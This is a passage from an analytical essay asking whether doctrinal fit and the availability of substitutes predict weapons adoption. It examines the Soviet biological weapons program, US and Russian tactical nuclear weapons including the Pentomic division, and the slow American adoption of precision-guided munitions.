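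The convention has no system of inspections. American officials had known in 1969 that verification would be a problem, and Vannoy said that without visits to suspected sites the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether a country could produce the weapons. But the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reasoned that if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, an unverifiable treaty would not make it less secure.

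This follows from the low value the review placed on the weapons. A government that expects to lose something important by disarming will insist on checking that its rivals disarm too. The United States thought it was losing very little, so it could tolerate some risk of cheating. That reasoning did not protect it if the Soviet leadership valued biological weapons more highly.

### Who ran the Soviet program

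The Soviet program began in the 1920s. Zilinskas dates the decision to expand it to between 1969 and 1971, and the start of the new program to about 1972. The new program was meant to use genetic engineering, then a new technology, to make disease more useful to the military. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a long history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, calls the Soviet program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

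The Communist Party's leadership and the military General Staff made the most senior decisions. The Ministry of Defense had five microbiological facilities, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western governments did not learn the program's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

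The Soviet Union's purpose for the weapons is much less clear. In 1969 American analysts inferred from Soviet writings that the leadership grouped biological weapons with nuclear and chemical ones as means of mass destruction and kept them under tight political control. The analysts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to begin a strategic attack with biological weapons but might use them later in a general war, or secretly. They could be more specific about chemical weapons, because they had good indications that Soviet plans for nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads for certain battlefield missiles to be chemical.

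These estimates predate the expansion. Zilinskas writes that the leadership later ordered the Ministry of Defense to develop strategies and tactics for using biological weapons. The order is evidence that the leadership intended to find a military role for them, but it does not show that the armed forces found one.

### What drove the expansion

Suspicion of the United States was probably one cause of the Soviet expansion. In documents from before 1970, the Soviets already assumed that NATO would use biological weapons in a war. American intelligence then added to this suspicion by spreading false stories that the United States was still secretly making them, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a report on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history. The two historians contend that the stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production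 massively.

Wampler adds that the discovery of the CIA's stock probably encouraged the same belief. The discovery cannot explain why the Soviet program began, because the Senate committee did not reveal the stock until 1975, but it could have helped officials in Moscow defend the existing program. The false stories are more likely to have been an early cause, though the evidence connects them more directly to the growth of anthrax production than to the decision to start the program.

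Scientists also stood to gain from the program. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and Zilinskas argues that researchers chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country's laboratories. A promise of new weapons could attract support that was unavailable to basic research. Once the program began, the ministries and institutes involved presumably had staff and budgets to protect.

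Secrecy made the Soviet expansion easier. In Washington, the State Department, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser could challenge the Joint Chiefs, and outside scientists could publish criticism. The Soviet public could not object to a program it did not know about, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

Secrecy also weakens the explanation from doctrine, because a hidden weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defense commissar, publicly declared that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an aggressor that used them first. Zilinskas writes that civilian leaders considered this deterrent threat a gross indiscretion because they wanted to appear purely defensive. After 1972 an open threat would also have revealed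 that the country was breaking the convention. The remaining uses were retaliation, secret attacks and attacks late in a nuclear war. For that last use, biological weapons would have been as redundant for the Soviet Union as for the United States.

Bureaucratic interest therefore explains the program's size and persistence somewhat better than doctrine does. This conclusion is tentative because nearly all the witnesses are scientists, who could describe their own ambitions in detail but knew much less about what the General Staff wanted. The scientists also needed the party's leaders to launch the program, and those leaders may have had a strategic reason that remains unknown because the archives are closed. Perhaps the leaders accepted that existing biological weapons suited military plans badly and hoped that genetic engineering would correct this.

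### Whether stockpiling without assimilation rescues the hypothesis

The two-factor hypothesis predicts the American decision well. Biological weapons fit American plans poorly, nuclear weapons served most of the same purposes, and even the Joint Chiefs put up little resistance. The hypothesis also predicts that the Soviet Union would neglect or abandon biological weapons, but the Soviet Union built a network of more than 50 facilities and ran it for about two decades.

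A defender of the hypothesis could reply that its prediction still holds because the Soviet armed forces stockpiled biological weapons without assimilating them. The lack of known exercises in 1969 supports this reply.

The reply is only partly fair. Armies did treat gas this way, but the lack of evidence that the Soviet army assimilated biological weapons may reflect the closed archives. At the October meeting Henry Loomis, an official of the US Information Agency, pointed out that biological weapons were best suited to secret use, which would not seem to require field exercises. A small special unit could be ready to use them without the rest of the army knowing. The usual signs of assimilation would then be absent whether or not commanders were relying on such weapons.

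This defense also does not explain why the United States closed its biological weapons program while the Soviet Union expanded its own. The American armed forces had not fully assimilated the weapons either, so by that standard the two countries had the same outcome. A forecaster in 1970 would have wanted to predict the difference between their programs, but the National Security Council staff got it wrong. Their summary stated that no nation was known to consider biological warfare "a vital or even an important link to its national security".

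The Soviet case should therefore count as a failure of the hypothesis to predict research, production and spending. It is undecided whether the hypothesis also failed to predict assimilation. Soviet war plans that assigned biological weapons to particular targets, or records of units training to deliver them, would show that it did.

### Programs that outlast their purpose

A weapons program can survive for a long time with little demand from the forces that would use it. Stalin purged the Soviet program's founder, Yakov Fishman, in 1937, and the secret police arrested many of the country's microbiologists. That year an infected researcher carried plague to Moscow, and the authorities moved the main military institute to an island. They moved it twice more during the Second World War, the second time to Kirov, where it still operates.

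The expanded program also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992 and admitted that it had violated the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the program was purely defensive. Zilinskas argued in 2016 that parts of it continued and could support a new one, but outsiders cannot check this because the military institutes remain closed to them.

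To predict spending as well as use, a forecaster needs to ask who benefits from a program and who can stop it. In 1969, the American program was cheap and its military sponsors were lukewarm, while its critics had access to the president. In the Soviet Union, many institutions had a stake in the work, and few people outside them knew enough to oppose it.

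## Tactical nuclear weapons: widely fielded, then mostly withdrawn by the United States

Tactical nuclear weapons, which governments often call nonstrategic, are meant for use on or near the battlefield rather than against an enemy's homeland. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganized its divisions to fight with them. It abandoned that structure within about six years but kept the weapons for another three decades, until President George H. W. Bush ordered most of them withdrawn in 1991. Russia also cut its stockpile deeply but still has about ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States.

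### Why the army wanted them

President Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953 promising to avoid another war like the one in Korea, and he wanted to hold down military spending. His administration planned to deter attacks by threatening massive nuclear retaliation, which was mainly the air force's job. An October 1953 policy document called nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in a war (Bacevich 1986, *The Pentomic Era*). The army lost money and troops, and many people doubted that it would matter in future wars. Having its own nuclear weapons offered the army a way to stay relevant.

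The army also had a military reason to want nuclear firepower, which could make up for its shortage of soldiers. Chinese forces in Korea had attacked in overwhelming numbers, and American commanders expected the Soviet Union to do the same in Europe (Williams 2022, *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army*).

The two-factor hypothesis would have yielded no clear prediction in 1953. Substitutability was low, since nothing else the government was willing to pay for seemed able to stop such a large army. But the fit with doctrine was poor, because American divisions fought by concentrating troops and guns, which made them ideal targets for an enemy with nuclear weapons. The US Army tried to resolve this conflict by redesigning itself around the weapon.

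The army started with a 280-millimeter cannon that fired atomic shells. The Honest John rocket followed in 1954, with a range of 22 miles, but it was inaccurate and weighed more than three tons. The army then developed the Little John, which a helicopter could carry. The smallest weapon was the Davy Crockett, fielded in 1961. It looked like a large recoilless rifle and gave a battalion commander a miniature atomic warhead with a range of a mile and a quarter. Planners also hoped to mount it on tanks, drones and a hybrid aircraft they called a flying jeep.

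These programs left less money for other equipment. In fiscal year 1957 the army spent more than 43 percent of its research and development budget on missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5 percent on new vehicles. Infantry supposedly needed armored carriers to survive on a nuclear battlefield, but the army's new carrier spent most of the decade in development.

### How the Pentomic division worked

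The name "Pentomic" combined the Greek word for five with "atomic". The Pentomic division replaced the ordinary infantry division's three regiments, each with three battalions, with five battle groups, each with five companies. General James Gavin, one of the reformers, wanted small units that the army was "not afraid of losing to one [nuclear] blast". The 101st Airborne Division converted first, in the fall of 1956, and shrank from about 17,000 soldiers to 11,486. According to a contemporary news report, Time's *The Pentomic Division*, the army's other 18 active divisions were to follow within two years.

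The design relied on dispersal. In defense, the battle groups would hold "islands of resistance" three to five miles apart. Enemy troops who gathered to attack an island would become a target for American nuclear weapons. In attack, a nuclear strike would blast a gap in the enemy's front, and ground troops would drive through it in column. Bacevich compares this to First World War generals' belief that enough shelling would leave their infantry little to do but advance.

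Battle groups so far apart would have had to fight largely on their own, so the plan assumed that junior commanders could act independently, radios could keep scattered units in touch, and aircraft could supply units the enemy had cut off. But the airborne division had only 37 helicopters, all with limited range and capacity, and the infantry and armored divisions had fewer.

In 1955 the army tested part of the idea in Nevada, in an exercise called Desert Rock VI. An armored force waited about two miles from a 30-kiloton explosion, began to advance eight minutes later, and passed within 900 meters of the blast point. Reporters were impressed, but the army called the exercise "an unrealistic maneuver" in a classified report. The army had postponed the test three times to get the right weather and had spent days positioning the vehicles. Crews had switched off their engines and radios and sealed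 themselves inside. When radiation in the leading tanks reached 10 roentgens an hour, the commander had to turn away from the objective. More than 100 trucks and other wheeled vehicles that the force needed for supplies, repairs and medical evacuation took no part.

### Why the army dropped it

The Pentomic division was hard to command. Abolishing the regiments removed a layer of headquarters, so a division commander had to deal directly with up to 16 subordinate units. A battle group's colonel directed five to nine companies, while a battalion commander normally had three to five, according to The National Interest's *How the U.S. Military Planned to Crush Russia if World War III*. Australia, Spain, Turkey and West Germany considered the structure and gave it up within a few years.

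Nuclear weapons also created a conflict over who should decide to use them, similar to the one the German army had faced over gas. Dispersed units needed commanders who could act without asking permission, but Williams notes that only division headquarters or higher could authorize a nuclear strike. A battalion commander might therefore have had to ask a distant headquarters before firing a Davy Crockett at enemies a mile away.

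The division was worse than its predecessor at non-nuclear war because it had less conventional firepower and could not sustain itself in continuous fighting. It also cost about 35 percent more per soldier. War games suggested that any use of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield would quickly lead to large-scale nuclear war.

Critics raised the main objections at the time, although many of the harshest verdicts come from generals who recorded their memories years later, when they knew how the experiment had ended. The military historian S. L. A. Marshall compared using atomic weapons on elusive enemies to "hunting fleas with an elephant gun". In 1959 Colonel Arthur Collins complained that the army talked about how nuclear weapons could help it and seldom about the harm they could do to it. An analyst who read the army's journals could have predicted trouble before President John F. Kennedy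 took office in 1961. The army began returning to three-brigade divisions in 1962.

This is the clearest case of an army rewriting its doctrine to fit a weapon, but the doctrine changed less than the new organization suggested. Williams points out that the army never put its nuclear tactics into an updated field manual. Senior officers described them in journals and books, but few officers in the battle groups trained in them. If doctrine means what a force teaches and rehearses, much of the army kept its old doctrine after the reorganization.

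Sickler (2021) argues in *The Technology Triad* that doctrine, equipment and shared beliefs about war all shape one another. If so, a force might make any weapon fit simply by changing its doctrine, and fit would not help predict which weapons it adopts. The Pentomic experiment suggests that this is difficult, because the army reorganized within a few years but could not change its radios, supply system and training as fast.

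Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the pentomic division* (2025) compares the nuclear threat of the 1950s with the drones over Ukraine, which also make it dangerous for troops to gather in one place. Plummer's *The Case for Caution* (2025) uses the Pentomic army as a warning against reorganizing American forces around AI before it is reliable in combat. The United States soon abandoned the Pentomic organization but not tactical nuclear weapons, although Plummer writes that it soon abandoned the weapons.

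### Why the weapons outlasted the division

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had tactical nuclear weapons too. Colonel William DePuy, who helped rebuild the army after Vietnam, agreed with Collins that a war fought with them would end in stalemate. But he argued that the United States had to keep its own because the Soviet Union could win if it alone had them.

A weapon kept for this purpose requires less of an army's doctrine, since units do not have to win battles with it. The American stockpile in Europe kept growing and passed 7,000 warheads by the early 1970s. The army retired the Davy Crockett around that time, but it replaced the Honest John with a newer nuclear missile, the Lance. Poor fit had ended the Pentomic division, but the army continued to adopt nuclear weapons. Low substitutability probably explains much of this continued adoption, because NATO still believed that Soviet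 conventional forces outnumbered its own.

Substitutability does not explain the Soviet stockpile. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army in Europe, yet outside estimates put its tactical arsenal around 1990 at roughly 15,000 to more than 20,000 warheads. DePuy's argument explains this better, because each side could justify its weapons by pointing to the other's. Substitutability still matters in a narrow sense, since tanks deter a nuclear strike less effectively than nuclear weapons do. But if an analyst counts matching the enemy as a mission, almost any arms race will seem to confirm the hypothesis.

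### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

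The United States and the Soviet Union promised these cuts in parallel, without a treaty or inspections. Bush did not make the American cuts conditional on Soviet ones. As with biological weapons in 1969, the lack of verification suggests that the American government did not expect to miss the weapons much.

Bush kept the air force's tactical bombs. About 100 of them are at European bases today, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that Russia has about ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States, which implies an American total of around 180. The Washington Times (2026) puts the whole American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads.

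*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public estimate for Russia, 1,794 tactical warheads out of a military stockpile of about 4,400, with low confidence in the exact number. Most of the missiles and aircraft that would deliver these warheads can also carry conventional weapons, so outsiders cannot work out the number of warheads by counting launchers. In March 2026 the US military command responsible for nuclear forces put the Russian total at "up to 2,000".

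| | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical warheads in the Cold War | More than 7,000 in Europe alone (early 1970s) | Roughly 15,000 to more than 20,000 (around 1990) |
| Tactical warheads in 2026 | About 180 | About 1,800 |
| Share of the military stockpile in 2026 | About 5 percent | About 41 percent |

The United States and Russia both gave up most of their tactical nuclear weapons. Russia's stockpile has fallen by about nine-tenths, and it kept shrinking long after the Cold War, since American estimates from around 2010 still ranged from 2,000 to more than 5,000 weapons. The question is why the United States cut its stockpile nearly to zero and Russia did not.

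### Why Russia kept more

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, the Soviet army broke up, and NATO, previously the weaker side in conventional forces, became the stronger. The United States could now use precision munitions for many tasks it had once assigned to nuclear weapons, such as destroying bridges, airfields and columns of tanks. Russia had fewer precision munitions and faced a stronger opponent. Kristensen and colleagues describe Russia's tactical warheads as partly a way to make up for this conventional weakness.

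As with the sea drone, a tactical nuclear weapon is worth more to the side with poorer alternatives, such as a navy that expects to lose a conventional battle. The distribution of Russia's tactical warheads is consistent with this. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists 767 for the navy, the largest share, and 488 for aircraft. It lists 307 for air, missile and coastal defense and 232 for ground-launched missiles.

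Changes within the Russian forces are better evidence than the comparison between countries, because the country stays the same. The missile defense system around Moscow uses 68 nuclear-tipped interceptors, which can destroy an incoming warhead without hitting it. Its planned successor may rely more on conventional warheads or direct hits, and more advanced air defenses might also make nuclear warheads unnecessary. The navy has been replacing some of its older nuclear-capable weapons with purely conventional ones. It would strongly support the hypothesis if Russia gave up nuclear warheads in the roles where its conventional weapons improve and kept them elsewhere.

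The war in Ukraine is a less favorable test. Russia has lost a lot of conventional equipment since 2022, so it should now value tactical nuclear weapons more. Kristensen and colleagues expect their relative importance to hold or grow. Russia rehearsed their use in a three-phase exercise in the summer of 2024. Later that year it lowered its published threshold for nuclear use against a conventional attack, from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territory. But the number of warheads has not grown much, even though American commanders predicted in 2020 that it would. Russia may have enough already, or its factories may be too busy with conventional weapons.

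Russia also keeps tactical nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to substitutes. Many of its likely targets are close enough to its borders to reach with short-range weapons. Tactical warheads also help it match the combined arsenals of the United States, Britain and France.

### Other explanations

#### The nuclear taboo

Price and Tannenwald argue that a taboo developed around nuclear weapons, mainly in the United States, and later spread to other countries. In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation and considered its conventional forces weak. It still did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in the crises over Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, or to help the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Substitutability cannot easily explain this restraint. But Price and Tannenwald date the stigma to the far more powerful thermonuclear weapons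 of the 1950s, so it cannot fully explain the earliest cases. They also mention other reasons for the restraint, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military effectiveness, allied opinion and chance.

Price and Tannenwald's example from 1991 is weaker. They think a small nuclear weapon could have worked against Iraq in the desert, but American officials effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons. The American-led coalition was winning easily without them, so substitutability explains the decision just as well.

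The nuclear taboo explains the non-use of tactical weapons better than it explains the American withdrawals. The taboo had taken hold long before 1991, yet the United States kept thousands of these weapons in Europe throughout the 1970s and 1980s. A taboo that was strongest in the United States could still explain why it kept fewer tactical weapons than Russia. It may also have made conventional substitutes more attractive, because a president could actually order their use.

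#### Fear of escalation

The war games of the 1950s gave both sides good reason to fear that a battlefield strike would lead to an exchange of strategic missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, that weapons able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads add to the danger, because the side under attack may not know which kind is coming. This fear helps explain why nobody used the weapons. But the risk was much the same for Moscow and Washington, so it does not explain why Moscow kept far more of them. A weaker state may even want some risk of escalation, because it can deter a stronger one from attacking.

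#### The end of the Cold War

The best explanation for the timing of the withdrawal is that much of what the United States gave up had lost its purpose, whether or not a conventional weapon could have replaced it. By late 1991 Germany had reunified and Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe. Short-range American missiles based in West Germany could reach little except countries that were no longer enemies.

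However, the cuts began before the Cold War ended. NATO decided in 1979 to remove 1,000 American warheads from Europe and in 1983 to remove another 1,400, both at times of high tension with the Soviet Union. The end of the Cold War also cannot explain by itself why Russia kept so many tactical nuclear weapons. The explanation must include that it left Russia weaker in conventional forces, and so it depends on substitutability too.

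#### The cost and danger of guarding warheads

After the failed coup, American officials worried about who would control Soviet warheads scattered across a disintegrating country. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to bring them back to central depots. This concern probably affected the speed and form of the withdrawals more than any battlefield consideration did.

Guarding warheads is also expensive. Russia has about 40 permanent nuclear storage sites. It has been upgrading a depot at Asipovichy in Belarus, where Kristensen and colleagues identified four layers of fencing, a guarded entrance, air defense positions, a new rail line and military housing nearby. Such costs make tactical weapons less attractive to any state with a good alternative. Russia has kept its tactical weapons despite the costs, presumably because it expects more from them.

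### Renewed interest

Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in December 2023 that shipments of Russian nuclear warheads to Belarus were complete, and a year later that the country had "dozens" of them. President Vladimir Putin has also said that Russia has deployed tactical nuclear weapons there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence of warheads in Belarus as of March 2026, and workers were still building the rail line at Asipovichy. Russia has, however, supplied Belarus with Iskander missile launchers and refitted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. It also appears to have deployed the Oreshnik there, a longer-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

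NATO is modernizing as well. The United States finished producing and deploying a new version of its tactical bomb, the B61-12, in 2024. Britain plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, which would restore a role the Royal Air Force gave up in 1998.

The larger change would be a new nuclear cruise missile for the American navy. The navy stored its earlier nuclear cruise missiles ashore after 1991 and retired them in the early 2010s. Kristensen and Korda consider the new missile a direct violation of an American pledge from 1992. Depending on the warhead, the missile could lead to the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996.

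This seems to contradict the hypothesis, because the US Navy already has accurate conventional cruise missiles, and supporters of the new missile mostly accept that those can destroy the same targets. They want it to deter Russia from using a small nuclear weapon, in case Russia doubts that the United States would answer with a much larger one. DePuy made a similar argument. Critics reply that the air force's bombs already provide this deterrent. The dispute is partly about substitutability, but weapons tests cannot settle it because it concerns how Russian leaders would judge an American threat. The missile is still in development, so the navy has not yet adopted it.

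## Precision munitions: why they spread, and why it took decades

Precision munitions are bombs, shells and missiles that correct their course toward a target after release. The United States eventually used them for many tasks it had once assigned to tactical nuclear weapons, but the change was slow. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, and the bombs were accurate from the start. Yet in the 1991 Gulf War, more than 90% of the munitions that American aircraft used were still unguided.

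Under the two-factor hypothesis, the US Air Force should have adopted precision munitions faster, because destroying bridges, bunkers and power plants was central to its plans and ordinary bombs did it badly.

### What guidance changed

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb fitted with a nose sensor and steering fins. An aircrew points a laser at the target, the sensor detects the reflected light, and the fins guide the bomb toward it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the idea in 1965 was a cheap kit that crews could bolt onto standard bombs.

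Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aiming point that contains half the hits. In *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, the air force historian Richard Hallion gives the number of unguided 2,000-pound bombs that aircraft at medium altitude would have to drop for a 90 percent chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target. The same calculation works for guided bombs. If each bomb independently has a probability *p* of hitting, the probability that at least one of *n* bombs hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

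The table's hit rates for guided bombs come from Barry Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007). Barry Watts is a retired US Air Force officer, not the legal scholar Sean Watts.

| Bomb and war | Typical miss | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, Second World War | 3,300 feet | 0.025 percent | 9,070 |
| Unguided, Korea | 1,000 feet | 0.2 percent | 1,100 |
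| Unguided, Vietnam | 400 feet | 1.3 percent | 176 |
| Laser-guided, Vietnam (1969) | About 10 feet when the guidance worked | 61 percent | 3 |
| Laser-guided, from F-117 aircraft (1991) | — | About 80 percent | 2 |

The number of unguided bombs needed to hit a target rises roughly with the square of the CEP. Between Korea and Vietnam, the CEP fell by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs needed by a factor of 6.25. Better aircraft and bombsights had cut the requirement by 98 percent before laser guidance arrived, which helps explain why many officers expected ordinary bombs to keep improving. Congressional auditors later argued that the F-117's hit rate may have been as low as 55 percent, but even at that rate three bombs would have been enough.

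The gain against real targets was smaller, though still large. According to Air Force Magazine's *To Bomb a Bridge* (2001), destroying one bridge took about 240 tons of bombs in 1944, 200 tons in 1965 and 12.5 tons with laser guidance in 1972.

The most famous of these bridges was at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam. American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against it between 1965 and 1968 and lost 11 planes, but never brought down a span. On May 13, 1972, 14 fighters attacked it with 24 laser-guided and 48 unguided bombs, knocking one end off its support. Trains could not cross for the rest of the year. But the North Vietnamese soon got trucks moving again, and American aircraft had to return.

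Guided bombs also let air forces attack targets that had been off limits. In June 1972 they destroyed three generators at the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the dam the generators stood on. Unguided bombs were hardly a substitute against a target like this.

### From Vietnam to Iraq

American forces dropped just under 30,000 guided bombs in Southeast Asia, according to Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional education. Laser-guided bombs probably made up no more than a third of one percent of the total tonnage dropped there.

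The table below shows the share of guided weapons in four later air campaigns. The counts for the two wars against Iraq come from StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003). The totals and percentages for the other two campaigns come from Aviation Week's *Precision*.

| Campaign | Guided | Unguided | Guided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 17,000 | 210,000 | 7 percent |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | About 8,000 | About 15,000 | 35 percent |
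| Afghanistan, first months, 2001 | About 4,800 | About 3,200 | 60 percent |
| Iraq, 2003 | 18,467 | 9,251 | 67 percent |

Sources disagree most about the guided share in the 1999 campaign. Early in the campaign, the Los Angeles Times' *Almost All U.S. Airstrikes Involve ‘Smart’ Bombs* quoted officials who put it at nearly 100 percent of American strikes. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart bombs' move to center stage in US arsenal* later gave 98 percent for American aircraft. The 35 percent figure covers the whole alliance and probably includes many unguided bombs that heavy bombers dropped later in the campaign.

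Between the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, the share of weapons that were guided rose about ninefold, but the number of guided weapons hardly changed. The share rose because American aircraft had almost stopped dropping unguided bombs. The 2003 campaign also involved fewer combat sorties, about 21,000 compared with 70,000 in 1991, so the rising share makes the growth in the use of guided weapons look larger than it was.

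Guided bombs were a minority of the bombs dropped in the 1991 Gulf War, but Hallion told The Christian Science Monitor that they accounted for nearly 75 percent of the targets that aircraft hit. The air force committed itself to guided weapons after the war.

The US Navy took longer than the air force to assimilate laser-guided bombs. Its aircraft dropped 632 of them in 1991, compared with the air force's 8,345, partly because aircraft carriers have limited space for munitions. The navy still hadn't fully assimilated the weapon by the first months of the war in Afghanistan, when about half of the laser-guided bombs its aircraft dropped on air defense targets missed. Crews had trained little with them, and the equipment for aiming the laser was unreliable.

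### Why the air force waited

Cost explains the slow spread of guided missiles better than it explains that of guided bombs. In 2006 a basic laser-guided bomb cost about $24,000, while the navy had paid an average of nearly $2 million for each Tomahawk cruise missile. Watts (2013) calculates in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* that long-range cruise missiles made up only 3 percent of the guided weapons that American forces used in the four campaigns.

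Guided bombs cost more than unguided ones but can make destroying a target cheaper. After the Gulf War, a Pentagon advisory panel found that one ton of guided munitions typically replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones and saved 35 to 40 tons of fuel.

Weather was a more serious obstacle, because clouds, smoke and haze block a laser beam. During an eleven-day bombing campaign against North Vietnam in December 1972, crews could use laser-guided bombs for only one eight-hour period. General John Vogt had relied on the bombs earlier that year as air commander in Vietnam. When he later commanded American air forces in Europe, he doubted they would be much use there, because he expected darkness or very bad weather for nine months of the year.

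But the air force did little to solve this problem. In the late 1980s, the air force and navy successfully tested cheap inertial guidance kits, which steer a bomb by measuring its motion and do not need a view of the target. Both services then ignored the kits until after the Gulf War.

The air force also thought it had a good substitute for guided bombs. The F-16's computer continuously showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land. Pilots did so well with it on practice ranges that many officers considered unguided bombs from an F-16 nearly as effective as guided ones, and considerably cheaper. Watts considers this "smart-jet, dumb-bomb" philosophy perhaps the main reason for the delay.

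The F-16's accuracy depended on flying low. An aiming error of 5 milliradians makes a bomb miss by 5 feet for every 1,000 feet to the target. If a pilot in a 45-degree dive releases a bomb at 3,500 feet, the target is about 4,950 feet away and the bomb misses by about 25 feet. In 1991 Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles made low flying too dangerous, so pilots often released their bombs from around 18,000 feet. In the same dive from that height, the target is about 25,500 feet away and the bomb misses by about 127 feet. A miss that large would leave most small targets standing, so the substitute that had worked in training was inadequate in the war.

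Guided bombs fit the air force's mission but fit less well with its identity. Pilots' attachment to their aircraft explains resistance to these bombs better than pride in manual aiming does. Air force leaders preferred buying new planes to buying new munitions. Watts, who flew in Vietnam, suspects that some fighter pilots resisted guided bombs because the bombs made aiming by hand, a skill that earned pilots respect, less important. But the F-16's computer also made that skill less important, and the fighter force embraced the computer, which came with a new plane.

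Guided bombs are also of little use unless someone knows exactly where the target is. In 1991 American forces almost never managed to destroy Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when nearby aircrews had seen them fire. Only 20 percent of sorties in that war received or changed their targets after takeoff. By 2003, according to initial data, more than 90 percent received updated target information in flight.

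The large stock of ordinary bombs was at first a substitute for guided weapons and made them seem less necessary. It later became a complement as well, and helped guided weapons spread, because kits could add guidance to the existing bombs. Laser kits came first. The National Academies describe the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), which American aircraft first used in combat in 1999, as a kit that adds satellite and inertial guidance to an existing bomb. JDAM works through clouds, so it made the stock accurate in almost any weather.

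### AirLand Battle and the search for a conventional defense

The US Army had its own reason to want precision munitions. In a war in Europe, Soviet forces planned to attack in echelons, or waves, with follow-on forces moving up behind the leading divisions to exploit any gap they opened. NATO expected to be outnumbered and had long relied on tactical nuclear weapons to stop such an attack.

AirLand Battle, which the army adopted in 1982, offered a conventional alternative. Commanders would fight the first wave at the front while aircraft and long-range weapons delayed and broke up the forces behind it, and would then counterattack before the enemy could recover. NATO endorsed a related plan, Follow-On Forces Attack, in 1984.

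The search for suitable weapons had begun earlier. In 1975 a Pentagon research program concluded that conventional munitions that almost never missed could replace nuclear ones in many situations. In 1978 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental military technology, started a project called Assault Breaker. Airborne radar would find armored columns deep behind the front, and missiles with a range of 100 to 120 kilometers would release small guided munitions, called submunitions, over them within minutes. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the concept was feasible.

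Such weapons fit AirLand Battle very well, and the main alternative was nuclear weapons. Yet the army bought few of them. In 2007 it had only 75 of the missiles that carried guided anti-tank submunitions. Each had cost nearly $1.7 million, and crews needed detailed intelligence to use them. The Soviet columns the army wanted them for had also disappeared.

The Copperhead, a laser-guided artillery shell for destroying tanks, had similar trouble. Engineers struggled to make its parts survive the shock of firing, and its unit cost rose by around 550 percent. The army had planned to buy 133,058 shells but bought 24,845.

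Plummer considers AirLand Battle one of the most successful changes in American doctrine, but argues that its assumptions about deep strikes appeared more in PowerPoint diagrams than on the battlefield. The precision weapons that spread most widely were cheap bombs for fixed targets, and the laser-guided ones predated AirLand Battle by 14 years. An analyst in 1982 who looked only at the army's doctrine would probably have overestimated the importance of expensive missiles for attacking moving tanks.

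### Soviet theory without Soviet weapons

By the early 1980s Soviet officers had described in detail a reconnaissance-strike complex that would combine precision munitions, wide-area sensors, and automated command. They expected it to find and destroy targets almost in real time, at ten times the depth possible in the Second World War, and each shot to have a 60 to 90 percent chance of destroying its target. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1984 that new conventional weapons would come closer to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness.

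The Soviet Union lacked what Horowitz calls the "adoption capacity" to build such a system. It was up to ten years behind the United States in the necessary computer technology, and its economy was failing. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he chose to back away from the military competition and restructure the economy.

The Soviet case is an imperfect test of doctrinal fit. Soviet doctrine had long emphasized attacking deep behind the front, so reconnaissance-strike technology suited it in one respect. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that Soviet theorists also saw the American version as a threat to their reliance on larger numbers and attacks in echelons, so their articles partly described something they feared. Either way, a forecaster who used those articles to predict what Soviet units would soon have would have been badly wrong.

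### The spread to other states

Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the Soviet idea for American use, and it shaped the 1990s debate over a "revolution in military affairs". Many American observers expected other countries to copy the new way of fighting fairly quickly. Twenty years later, Watts found that long-range precision strike was still almost an American monopoly.

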